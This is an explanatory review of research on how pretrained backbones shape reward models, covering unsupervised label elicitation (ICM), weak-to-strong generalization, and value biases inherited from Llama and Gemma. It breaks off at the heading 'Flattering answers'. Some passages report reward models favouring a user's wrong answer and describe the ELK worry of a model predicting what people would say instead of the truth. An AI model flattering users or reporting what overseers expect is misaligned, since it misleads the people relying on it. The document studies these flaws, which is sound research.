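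I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Wen and colleagues started α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

Two thousand true-or-false examples have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to score, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give eight randomly chosen examples random labels.
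2. Pick an example, usually an unlabelled one, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given all the other labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two examples involved and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T).
5. Return to step 2.

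T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls to about 1.2 after 2,000 steps of the search. With α at 50, a change that lowers P by 0.1 lowers U by 5. The search keeps such a change about 61% of the time at the start and about 1% after 2,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor set of labels that no single change would improve.

The eight random labels are a compromise. With none, the model had too little context to understand the task and scored close to chance. When the researchers gave every example a random label at the start, the search often got stuck.

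### An example with three comparisons

Suppose that ICM has to label three invented comparisons:

- "How long should I boil an egg?" Response A is "Ten minutes for a firm yolk" and B is "Eggs come from hens".
- "What is the capital of Peru?" Response A is "Peru is in South America" and B is "Lima".
- "How many miles is 5 km?" Response A is "Kilometres are metric" and B is "About 3.1".

The table shows three ways of choosing the winners. Each number is the probability a model might give that winner after seeing the other two labels.

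| Comparison | Helpful response always wins | One label flipped | Unhelpful response always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | A: 0.9 | A: 0.6 | B: 0.5 |
| Peru | B: 0.8 | B: 0.6 | A: 0.5 |
| Miles | B: 0.8 | A: 0.2 | A: 0.5 |
| P (sum of logarithms) | −0.55 | −2.63 | −2.08 |
| 50 × P | −28 | −132 | −104 |

The first set of labels scores highest. Flipping one label makes it improbable and makes the other two harder to predict. The last set also follows a rule, but the rule conflicts with the words "more helpful" in the claim, so the claim's wording provides some of the guidance that labels normally would.

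The formula's penalty for contradictions can be too small to prevent them. Each comparison appears as two opposite claims, which makes six claims here. If the model labelled all six true, each label would be very easy to predict from the others. At a probability of 0.95 each, 50 × P is about −15. The three contradictions, each counted twice in the formula, bring U down to −21. The sensible labels score lower, at −55, if both versions of each claim have the same probabilities as before.

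This is why ICM repairs contradictions directly in step 3 instead of relying on the penalty. When Wen and colleagues removed logical consistency from the method, the search on preference data almost always ended with every example given the same label.

### Self-labels against human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on Alpaca, a dataset of user queries with two responses each. The model had only been pretrained, so instruction tuning can't explain the results. They used about 2,000 examples for training and 933 for testing.

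| Source of the labels | Accuracy on Alpaca |
|---|---|
| None (zero-shot prompting) | About 50 |
| One human rater per pair | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.2 |
| The model itself, using ICM | 68.0 |

The test labels were the majority vote of four raters, but the training data had only one rater's judgement per pair. Self-labels therefore beat single-rater labels, but they might not beat majority-vote labels. The advantage is also small, and with 933 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of examples alone.

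The rise from 50% to 68% is more striking. The 50% is the zero-shot score, meaning that the model judged each pair without seeing any labelled examples. It did no better than chance, even with a prompt that Anthropic had carefully optimised to make pretrained models behave like assistants. ICM added 18 points without any information about what raters preferred, beyond the words "helpful and harmless". The backbone must already have had most of the knowledge it needed to reach 68%, but the zero-shot prompt didn't get the model to use it.

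A low zero-shot score is therefore poor evidence that a backbone lacks knowledge. This weakens Wen and colleagues' argument that Llama's near-chance zero-shot scores suggest it hadn't memorised the benchmarks during pretraining. A prompt that fails to bring out the model's judgement might also fail to bring out its memory.

Self-labels also have an advantage beyond their accuracy. The researchers made a second set of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and the model learned less from them. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) ran a similar test in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* and found that coherent labels beat equally accurate but less coherent ones by about eight points on opinion surveys, and by less on preference pairs. Errors that fit a pattern the model has already learned seem to impair its training less than random ones.

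*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of the model's answers, using the pretrained model as the prior (the starting assumption about which answers are plausible). In this theory, pretraining provides the guidance that labels normally would.

### Simpler methods do almost as well

The search itself may contribute little. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tried several methods that need less compute on the same datasets. On Alpaca, putting a single randomly labeled example in the prompt brought accuracy to within 1 point of the accuracy from prompts with correct labels. A random label carries no information about what people prefer, so the example must have helped by showing the model the task and the answer format.

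A stray space at the end of Wen and colleagues' prompts caused part of the original problem. Llama's training text rarely has a space there unless a number follows, so the model mostly predicted numbers instead of "True" or "False". Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy only slightly, so the formatting error doesn't explain most of the gap.

Random labels were less effective on two other datasets, which cover school mathematics and common misconceptions. Across all three datasets, random labels recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels. The researchers then reused the model's predictions as examples for the next round, while removing contradictions between them. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap without using ICM's search.

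Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and the original settings, the accuracy of its Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. A user without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop. The search also takes a lot of compute, because scoring each change means predicting every existing label again. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 predictions, and the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of examples. One member of the team, Fabien Roger, was also an author of the original paper. A researcher supervising follow-up work said in the comments on the forum post announcing *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that they had also become more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential.

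These criticisms strengthen the case that the knowledge comes from pretraining, since even a meaningless label can bring much of it out. But all the results so far used about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while the self-labelling methods mostly stopped improving or collapsed. Apparently, the first couple of thousand labels mostly bring out what the backbone already knows, and larger sets teach it something new.

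How well self-labelling works also depends on the kind of judgement. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to questions from ETHICS, the collection Anthropic used in its 2021 experiments. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's accuracy at judging whether an action was clearly wrong rose from 65% to 86%. Its accuracy at choosing the more pleasant of two events, which is closer to a preference pair, rose only from 52% to 60%. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the second task rose from 76% to 82%.

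### A reward model from 5,000 self-labelled pairs

Wen and colleagues also used their method to train reward models for Anthropic's chatbots. Real conversations can run to thousands of tokens, too long for hundreds of examples to fit in one prompt, so the researchers used fine-tuning instead of prompting. The pretrained model first labelled all the pairs, which the researchers then divided into several groups. For each group, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups and used it to relabel that group. When two labels contradicted each other, they kept the one in which the model was more confident. They repeated the process several times.

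The table shows the average RewardBench accuracy of reward models trained on the resulting labels.

| Backbone | 512 self-labelled pairs | 5,000 self-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, pretrained | 63 | 69 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, pretrained | 74 | 79 |

Switching to the stronger backbone added 10 or 11 points, about twice the gain from using ten times as many pairs. This would be expected if the labels can contain only information already in the backbone.

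For comparison, the researchers trained the same backbones on production-quality human labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on self-labels. Its advantage was clearest on two difficult parts of the test. On one of these, in mathematics, it reached 66%, while most of the other reward models were close to chance. With Haiku, self-labels were slightly better than human labels.

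Human labels therefore helped the stronger backbone more, but only when there were enough of them. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the paper reports that the self-labelled model's 79% was about 6% higher than the result from 512 human labels. That means 512 human labels gave roughly 73% if the difference is in percentage points, or 75% if it is relative. Either figure is almost the same as the result from 512 self-labels. The extra human labels seem to have taught the model some judgements it couldn't draw from its pretraining.

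Wen and colleagues then used the two Claude 4 Sonnet reward models to train two assistants with reinforcement learning. The assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels learned faster and did better on chat and safety, but worse on mathematics and coding.

The assistants were scored by the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, another Anthropic model, and not by people. If that reward model shares biases with the self-labelled one, such as higher scores for a certain style of answer, it would overrate the assistant trained on self-labels. The two assistants scored about the same, but this doesn't show that users would rate them equally.

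An earlier version of the paper used Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its results were more favourable to self-labelling. The self-labelled reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for the human-labelled one, and the assistant trained with it won 60% of comparisons. A production reward model judged those comparisons too. The later result with a stronger backbone suggests that this advantage doesn't hold generally.

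### A hidden preference for the sun

To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and labelled that poem as the better one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama judged which poem was better without any hint about the sun. ICM did no better than guessing.

No method could have done better without labels, because the poems and instructions would have been the same if the invented person had disliked the sun. Llama can surely detect which poems mention the sun, but nothing in the poems or instructions indicated that this feature mattered, or whether the person liked or disliked it.

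Labels have to identify which feature decides the winner, though this may not take many of them. Suppose the backbone can recognise 1,000 features that might determine which poem wins, and each label rules out half of those remaining. About ten labels would then be enough to find the right one. Real raters are inconsistent and care about many things at once, so they would have to provide far more labels, but the model still wouldn't need to learn concepts it already has, such as what a sun is.

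Most real preferences are easier to guess than the preference for the sun. People generally like correct answers, and a pretrained model's training data includes plenty of text in which they say so. A company's rules about which requests to refuse, or how long an answer should be, are harder to guess, more like the preference for the sun. The final labels for Alibaba's Qwen reward model probably conveyed preferences of this kind, since they raised accuracy mainly on the company's own comparisons.

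A description of what users want can sometimes replace human labels. Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to predict which responses different kinds of chatbot users would prefer, such as those who want short, factual answers or an empathetic coach. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 picked the right response 78.7% of the time with self-labelled examples in the prompt and 79.2% of the time with human-labelled ones.

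Self-labelling works less well for groups that the backbone has learned little about. On survey questions, self-labelled examples did not significantly improve accuracy for Nigeria or Russia, and lowered it for Brazil. For these groups, human labels on the questions where the model's predictions were least certain helped more than the same number of human labels on arbitrary questions.

Self-labelling can also produce labels that reflect the wrong preference. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, had pretrained Llama models label political statements for factual correctness. With nearly all the methods they tried, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness. In another test, they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics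 problem, and most methods' accuracy at finding the correct solution fell by more than 10 points.

Canavan and colleagues tested simpler methods instead of ICM, and none of their datasets contained preference pairs, but a reward model could fail in the same way. If agreement with the user is more prominent in the backbone than helpfulness, labels based on agreement could be perfectly coherent but wrong.

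### Labels from a weaker model

If pretraining provides most of a reward model's knowledge, a strong backbone should also be able to learn from mediocre labels. OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels. They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

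PGR = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

The student is the larger model trained on the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, the student scores 61.5%, and the ceiling is 75%. The student has then recovered 1.5 of the 15 points between the weak model and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10%.

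On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. So most of the advantage of a larger backbone appeared only when the labels were good.

The two studies differ in where the label errors come from, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Alpaca results. ICM trains a model on its own labels, so the model can't learn a weaker model's mistakes from them. In OpenAI's experiment, the student could learn to copy the weak model's mistakes, and there are signs that it did. When the student was much larger than the weak model, its accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the best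 point raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels.

The studies also used different ceilings. Burns and colleagues compared their students with a large model trained on OpenAI's own preference data, while on Alpaca, Wen and colleagues compared theirs with a model trained on single judgements. The self-labelled Claude 4 Sonnet reward model also fell short against Anthropic's production-quality labels.

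Another experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that the task wasn't prominent enough in the pretrained student. They first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, with both good and bad responses, without showing it which ones raters preferred. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought the PGR to 30% to 40%, which still left most of the gap. Even that result may have depended on some extra help from the text, because some of the responses came from people or stronger models.

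Later experiments have had more success with weak labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a model with half a billion parameters to label comparisons of human-written answers from SHP. Chatbots with 7 and 14 billion parameters trained on these labels scored 55.8% on average against a baseline trained with supervised fine-tuning, compared with 53.9% for chatbots trained on human labels. Taking the small model's confidence into account raised the score to 56.6%. But the scores came from another preference model, and they measure chatbot quality rather than reward-model accuracy.

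*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) measured accuracy directly, using instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. The students often came close to the ceiling on the dataset that supplied the weak labels, but did much worse on other preference datasets. The results also show that PGR is unreliable when the weak model and the ceiling are almost equally accurate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The paper reports values as extreme as 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%.

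Penalising the student whenever its hidden states moved far from those of the original backbone improved transfer. After training on UltraFeedback with weak labels, the student beat its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons by 4.4 points with the penalty and 0.6 without it. The penalty didn't help everywhere. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 still scored 2.6 points below its much smaller teacher on the same comparisons.

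## Values that differ with the base model

Most benchmark pairs contain a better answer and a worse one. When a reward model helps to train a chatbot, it also has to rank good answers that differ in emphasis, such as advice to pursue an ambition and advice to stay close to family. Preference labels may give little guidance on these rankings, so the scores may depend more on the base model. A group at the University of Oxford looked for this dependence using a question that has no right answer.

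### Scoring the whole vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 answers for a model with a Gemma 2 backbone and 128,000 for one with a Llama 3 backbone. Scoring every token identifies each model's highest-scoring single-token answer with certainty.

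They tested ten leading reward models from RewardBench, four with Gemma backbones and six with Llama ones. Three of the ten came from Yang and colleagues, who had trained them with their regularised method. The researchers compared two of these that share the same preference data but have different backbones. Leaving out repeats that differ only in capitals or spacing, these were the two models' highest-scoring answers:

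| Backbone | Five highest-scoring words |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination |

("Sonder" is a recent coinage for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.)

The researchers then measured how similarly each pair of models ranked the tokens that all the vocabularies share. The ten models form 45 pairs, 21 of which have the same base model. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by much the same team, the choice of base model accounts for about 27% of the variance in these rankings.

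Other factors may explain some of that 27%. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and ranked in RewardBench's top five, while the Llama models had 3 or 8 billion and ranked between 10th and 20th. Models with the same base therefore tended to have similar sizes and benchmark ranks. When Christian and colleagues put base model, developer, size and rank into a single regression, rank accounted for almost all of the effect. In the best-fitting version, similarity in rank had a coefficient of 0.69 and a shared base model had one of 0.05. The base model could still matter a lot, since it may be why two reward models have similar ranks, but ten models are too few to tell.

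### Agency and communion

The follow-up paper made the comparison more systematic with a dictionary that psychologists use to measure values in text. The dictionary includes agency words, which concern a person's own goals ("success", "ability", "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friends"). The researchers wrote 27 versions of the question about the greatest thing and 27 of the question about the worst thing. They then took the median rank of each group of words for every model and prompt.

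On the question about the greatest thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On the question about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave high scores to words like "love" would rank them highly for either question.

The averages for the two families were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), so their results overlapped a great deal. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random result from the higher family would beat one from the lower family about 61% of the time.

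The Llama models' preference for agency is also only relative to the Gemma models. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. The Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma models averaged 5 and 0.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave a less clear result. When the question was about the greatest thing, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both questions, which looks more like a general preference for those words than a value.

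The 54 prompts are rewordings of two questions, and two of the four Gemma models are successive versions of one Skywork model, so the evidence is weaker than the number of measurements suggests. A bigger limitation is that the answers are single words, and a reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" may not score a paragraph about independence above one about friendship. Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score, and found similar themes. But their two- and three-token searches used only the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, so they can't show that the two families differ on longer answers.

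### Tracing the difference to token probabilities

If these preferences come from the backbone, they should be visible before reward-model training begins. The researchers measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and these preferences again reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The pattern appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, and was a little stronger in the instruction-tuned ones.

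The result for the pretrained versions is the study's most direct evidence that pretraining matters by itself, but pretrained models are hard to question. When *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave three of them multiple-choice questions about values, they picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so the researchers excluded those answers from their analysis. Ranking nouns by probability avoids this problem because there are no options to choose from, but the model may still rarely give the highest-ranked noun as an answer.

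In the 2025 paper, the twenty most probable first tokens from pretrained Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters after the "greatest thing" prompt were mostly punctuation and openers such as "The" and "Well", and "Love" was not among them. In the instruction-tuned version, "Love" came first. Pretraining may have supplied the difference between the model families, but instruction tuning made it far more prominent in what the model would write.

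The follow-up paper also describes the whole difference between two language models as if it were a reward. In theory, reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point produces these probabilities:

P_new(answer) = P_old(answer) × exp(β × reward) / Z

β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives the reward that would turn the old model into the new one:

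reward = (1/β) × log(P_new(answer) / P_old(answer)) + constant

With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, the formula gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Nobody trained Llama that way, but the researchers can use this reward to rank every token, as they did for real reward models.

The raw ratio has a practical flaw. It can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the token's average probability under the two models. If p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's:

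weighted score = (p + q)/2 × log(q/p)

The table shows the effect with invented probabilities.

| Answer | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | log(q/p) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stray fragment of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.2 | 0.00000005 |
| "Freedom" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.48 |

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". They then compared the copy with the original. When the test prompts used the same format as the training, exactly those ten words had the highest weighted scores.

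For the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama above, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 tokens shared by both vocabularies, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap usually grew with model size, which may partly be because the weighting gives a larger gap to models that put more of their probability on a single answer.

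The token list also includes words that aren't about agency. "Friend" and "Har", probably the beginnings of "Friendship" and "Harmony", were among the seven tokens that most favoured Llama.

It is still unclear how a preference carries over from token probabilities to reward scores. A reward model no longer has the layer that produces token probabilities. The backbone also computes the probability of "love" before reading that word, whereas a reward model computes its score from the hidden state after it. The preference must therefore be encoded somewhere in the hidden states, but the researchers leave the question of how to later work.

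Christian and colleagues also found that most of the ten reward models gave higher scores to words that appear more often in English, even when the prompt asked for the worst thing. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained significant in eight models when the prompt asked for the worst thing, five when it asked for the greatest and two when it asked for the best. The effect may come from pretraining, where language models learn word frequencies, but common words may also be better answers to a vague question.

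### Training on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs

The ten public reward models differ in training data and methods as well as backbone. To isolate the backbone's effect, the researchers trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) with identical settings. They used either about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork or subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a larger public collection. Each model trained on its pairs twice, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

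In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two families was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 updates, and then levelled off without closing. Each update used 16 pairs, so the narrowing ended before either model had been trained on all 77,000 pairs once. The two models' rankings moved towards each other as the gap narrowed. The Gemma model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama model came to rank "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

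Across the finished models, more pairs meant a smaller gap, and the source of the pairs made little difference.

| Backbones compared | Preference pairs | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely gone |
| Qwen2.5 and either of the others | Up to 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, regularised | More than 630,000 | Large |

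The researchers conclude that offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 preference pairs or more. That is more than either Skywork's earlier dataset or HelpSteer2 contains.

The estimate is rough because it rests on one reward model for each backbone and dataset, and on a single pair of value dimensions. It also doesn't fit well with the Skywork runs, where the gap stopped narrowing after 64,000 pairs and so wouldn't be expected to close with 40,000 more. One possible explanation is that where a run levels off depends on its planned length, as it would if the learning rate shrank on a schedule.

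The training setup may also have helped preserve the backbone's preferences. The researchers used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, and training every weight might have closed the gap with fewer pairs. Their backbones were also small. Public reward models with up to 27 billion parameters show the same difference, but nobody has measured how the number of pairs needed to close it changes with model size.

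The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap with the other two didn't narrow during the Skywork run, and if anything grew. The figure of 100,000 pairs therefore applies to one pair of backbones and isn't a general rule.

The regularised models in the last row come from Yang and colleagues and include the two that differed over "love" and "freedom". Because their method keeps the backbone's original output layer and its ability to generate text, it may also preserve the backbone's preferences. Determining how much of the remaining gap comes from the method would require an ordinary reward model trained on the same 630,000 pairs.

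Instruction tuning is the main reason these differences can't yet all be attributed to pretraining. Every controlled run started from a chat model, and Google, Meta and Alibaba each tuned theirs on different data. Repeating the runs from the pretrained versions would show how much of the gap remains without that tuning.

### Similar accuracy with different preferences

Two reward models with the same accuracy can disagree on many pairs. Each pair has two possible winners, so whenever the models disagree, exactly one of them matches the label. If both are 90% accurate, they can disagree on up to 20% of the pairs, because each can be wrong on a different 10%.

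Reward models with different values can easily have the same accuracy when raters are evenly divided. Suppose that a tenth of the test pairs come down to agency against communion, and that half of the labels go each way. A model that always picks the agency answer gets half of these pairs right, and so does one that always picks the communion answer, though the two disagree on every pair. A benchmark with no such pairs can't detect the difference at all. Training data has the same gap, since the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't correct a preference that the labelled pairs never test.

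Machine-learning researchers call this model multiplicity. It often comes from chance, such as the random weights at the start of training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* argues that the base model adds a systematic difference, since the gap between Llama and Gemma appears across developers, datasets and model sizes.

Reward models with similar base models can still differ in their values. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared scores for pairs of sentences that differed only in whether a pronoun was male or female. Skywork's older 8-billion-parameter model scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while ArmoRM did so in 49%. Both have 8-billion-parameter Llama backbones and similar RewardBench scores (92.8 and 90.5). Skywork's figure also depended on the prompt, falling to 61% with an explicit instruction to complete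 the text.

Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores avoided stereotypes about race and religion more often, but the link disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only with others from the same base-model family. They conclude that the family predicts this behaviour better than the benchmark score does. Families also differ in age, size and the preference data that developers tend to use with them, so the base model may not be the cause.

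*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) makes a better-controlled comparison using the newer Skywork models, which share one training recipe and 26 million pairs, far more than the Oxford group used. It measures how often a reward model favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested, on questions the model got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Backbone | Favours the user's wrong answer |
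|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Qwen3, 8 billion | 23.7% |
| Skywork | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.8% |
| Malik and colleagues' | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58.3% |

The Skywork model with the Llama backbone agreed with mistaken users more often than the other Skywork model, by 7 points, although it was more accurate on Skywork's seven benchmarks. Some of the backbone's influence may therefore remain even after training on 26 million pairs. Each model was tested only on questions it could answer, so the question sets differed, which could explain part of the gap.

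Changing the training made a much bigger difference than changing the backbone, with a gap of 27.5 points between the two Llama models. For this trait, at least, how a developer trains the model seems to matter more than which backbone they choose.

### The base model's effect on chatbots

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar lasting effect in chatbots. They described situations in which a speaker must comment on a friend's work, such as a cake the speaker privately rates one star out of five. The chatbot chose what the speaker would say from eight options, including polite evasions like "not amazing".

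The researchers fitted these choices with a model that psychologists had developed for polite speech in people. It gives each remark a value:

value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Information measures how well the listener could work out the speaker's real opinion from the remark. Kindness measures how good the remark would make the listener feel. Impression measures how well the remark conveys the mix of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be seen to have. The speaker is more likely to choose a remark the more valuable it is. The fitted weights show which of these a chatbot prioritizes.

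Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model, for eight combinations in all. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback raised the weight on information in both Qwen and Llama, as the researchers had expected. But with every combination of data and method, Qwen kept a higher weight on information and a lower weight on impression than Llama.

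The researchers attribute this to the choice of base model and its pretraining data. But both chatbots had already been instruction-tuned, so the study has the same ambiguity as the Oxford group's training runs. The training also used only one pass through the preference data, and longer training might have reduced the differences.

One measure that did converge was the polite-speech model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how far the speaker wants to seem informative rather than kind. After DPO, Qwen was close to 1 and Llama was lower. After reinforcement learning, all four combinations of chatbot and dataset ended up near 0.7. The same reward model, ArmoRM, scored the answers in all four, so it may have moved both chatbots towards its own balance. If so, a reward model could pass on values from its backbone to chatbots with a different one. Testing this would require a second reward model, trained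 on the same comparisons but with a different backbone.

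## Whether reward models inherit a model of the human rater

Reward models keep some of their base models' values, as the differences between those built on Llama and Gemma show. They may also inherit a model of the people who supply the labels, which would be more useful for predicting preferences. According to this hypothesis, a language model learns from its pretraining text what people tend to approve of, including by mistake, and training on comparisons mostly teaches it to express that knowledge as a score.

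### From predicting text to predicting approval

The argument has four steps:

1. Web text contains a great deal of praise and criticism. People thank each other for answers, complain about products and correct each other's mistakes.
2. A language model has to predict this text. The reply to a forum answer might begin "Thanks, that fixed it" or "That's wrong", and a model that can tell which is likelier has learned something about approval.
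3. People sometimes praise bad answers, so an accurate predictor of approval reproduces their mistakes. This predictor is the rater model.
4. A few thousand comparisons are enough to connect the new scoring layer to the rater model. The labels select it and don't have to build it.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to improve an essay that says Vikings wore horned helmets. Response A praises and polishes the essay. Response B points out that there is no good evidence for horned helmets. A large backbone was probably pretrained on enough history to identify B as right, and on enough conversation to predict that many readers would prefer A. The hypothesis is that the reward model's score follows what readers would prefer.

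A reward model scores higher on ordinary accuracy tests if it can predict raters' systematic mistakes. Suppose raters choose the worse response in 20 of 100 pairs, 10 times through carelessness and 10 times because of a common misconception. A model that always recognises the better response agrees with 80 of the labels, while one that also anticipates the misconception agrees with 90.

No published work seems to argue for all four steps, but several make part of the case. Wen and colleagues claim that pretrained models already represent concepts such as helpfulness, so training only has to elicit them. This claim is about the concepts themselves, not people's judgements of them. Li, Xu and colleagues argue from inverse reinforcement learning that next-token prediction contains a reward, but it is the reward writers were pursuing, not their readers' approval. The survey *Reward Modeling for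 Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also covers this argument.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes the most closely related problem. It imagines using human-labelled answers to train a model to report what another AI system knows. The model could learn to report the truth, or it could become a "human simulator" that predicts what a person would say. Both fit the labels equally well wherever people are right. Burns and colleagues connected this worry to pretraining in their work on weak labels. They warned that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which could make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors were in their experiments.

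### Three rival explanations

Most of the evidence for the hypothesis also fits other accounts of what a backbone contributes. The backbone might represent general features of quality, such as whether an answer is correct and relevant, without representing anyone's opinion of the answer. It might have leanings of its own that match no group of raters. Or the reward model might learn most of what matters from the labels, and the backbone might contribute little more than an ability to read.

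| Explanation | Accuracy with few labels | Transfer | Errors | Differences between backbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater model | High | Good wherever similar people judge | Match raters' errors, even kinds missing from the labels | Stronger backbones predict raters' errors better |
| General quality | High | Good wherever the standard is quality | Occur where the backbone lacks knowledge | Stronger backbones make fewer errors |
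| Backbone's own leanings | Depends on whether the leanings suit the raters | The leanings carry over to every task | Match no group of raters | Persist after training on the same labels |
| Labels | Low | Poor outside the training source | Match patterns in the training labels | Small after training on the same labels |

The evidence in the first two columns doesn't show whether a reward model has learned to model the rater or to predict general quality. Training on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board worked well for general chat, but the votes could have selected either kind of predictor. That transfer is still evidence against an extreme version of the label explanation. The poems about the sun are evidence against extreme versions of the other three explanations, because no backbone can supply a preference that only the labels reveal.

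Differences between backbones are more informative. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that reward models built on different backbones kept different values despite identical training data, which supports the view that some of their leanings don't come from any rater. But a reward model could have these leanings and also a model of the rater. The best evidence should come from pairs of responses that raters predictably misjudge, because a reward model that predicts raters would choose differently on them from one that recognises quality.

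### Flattering answers

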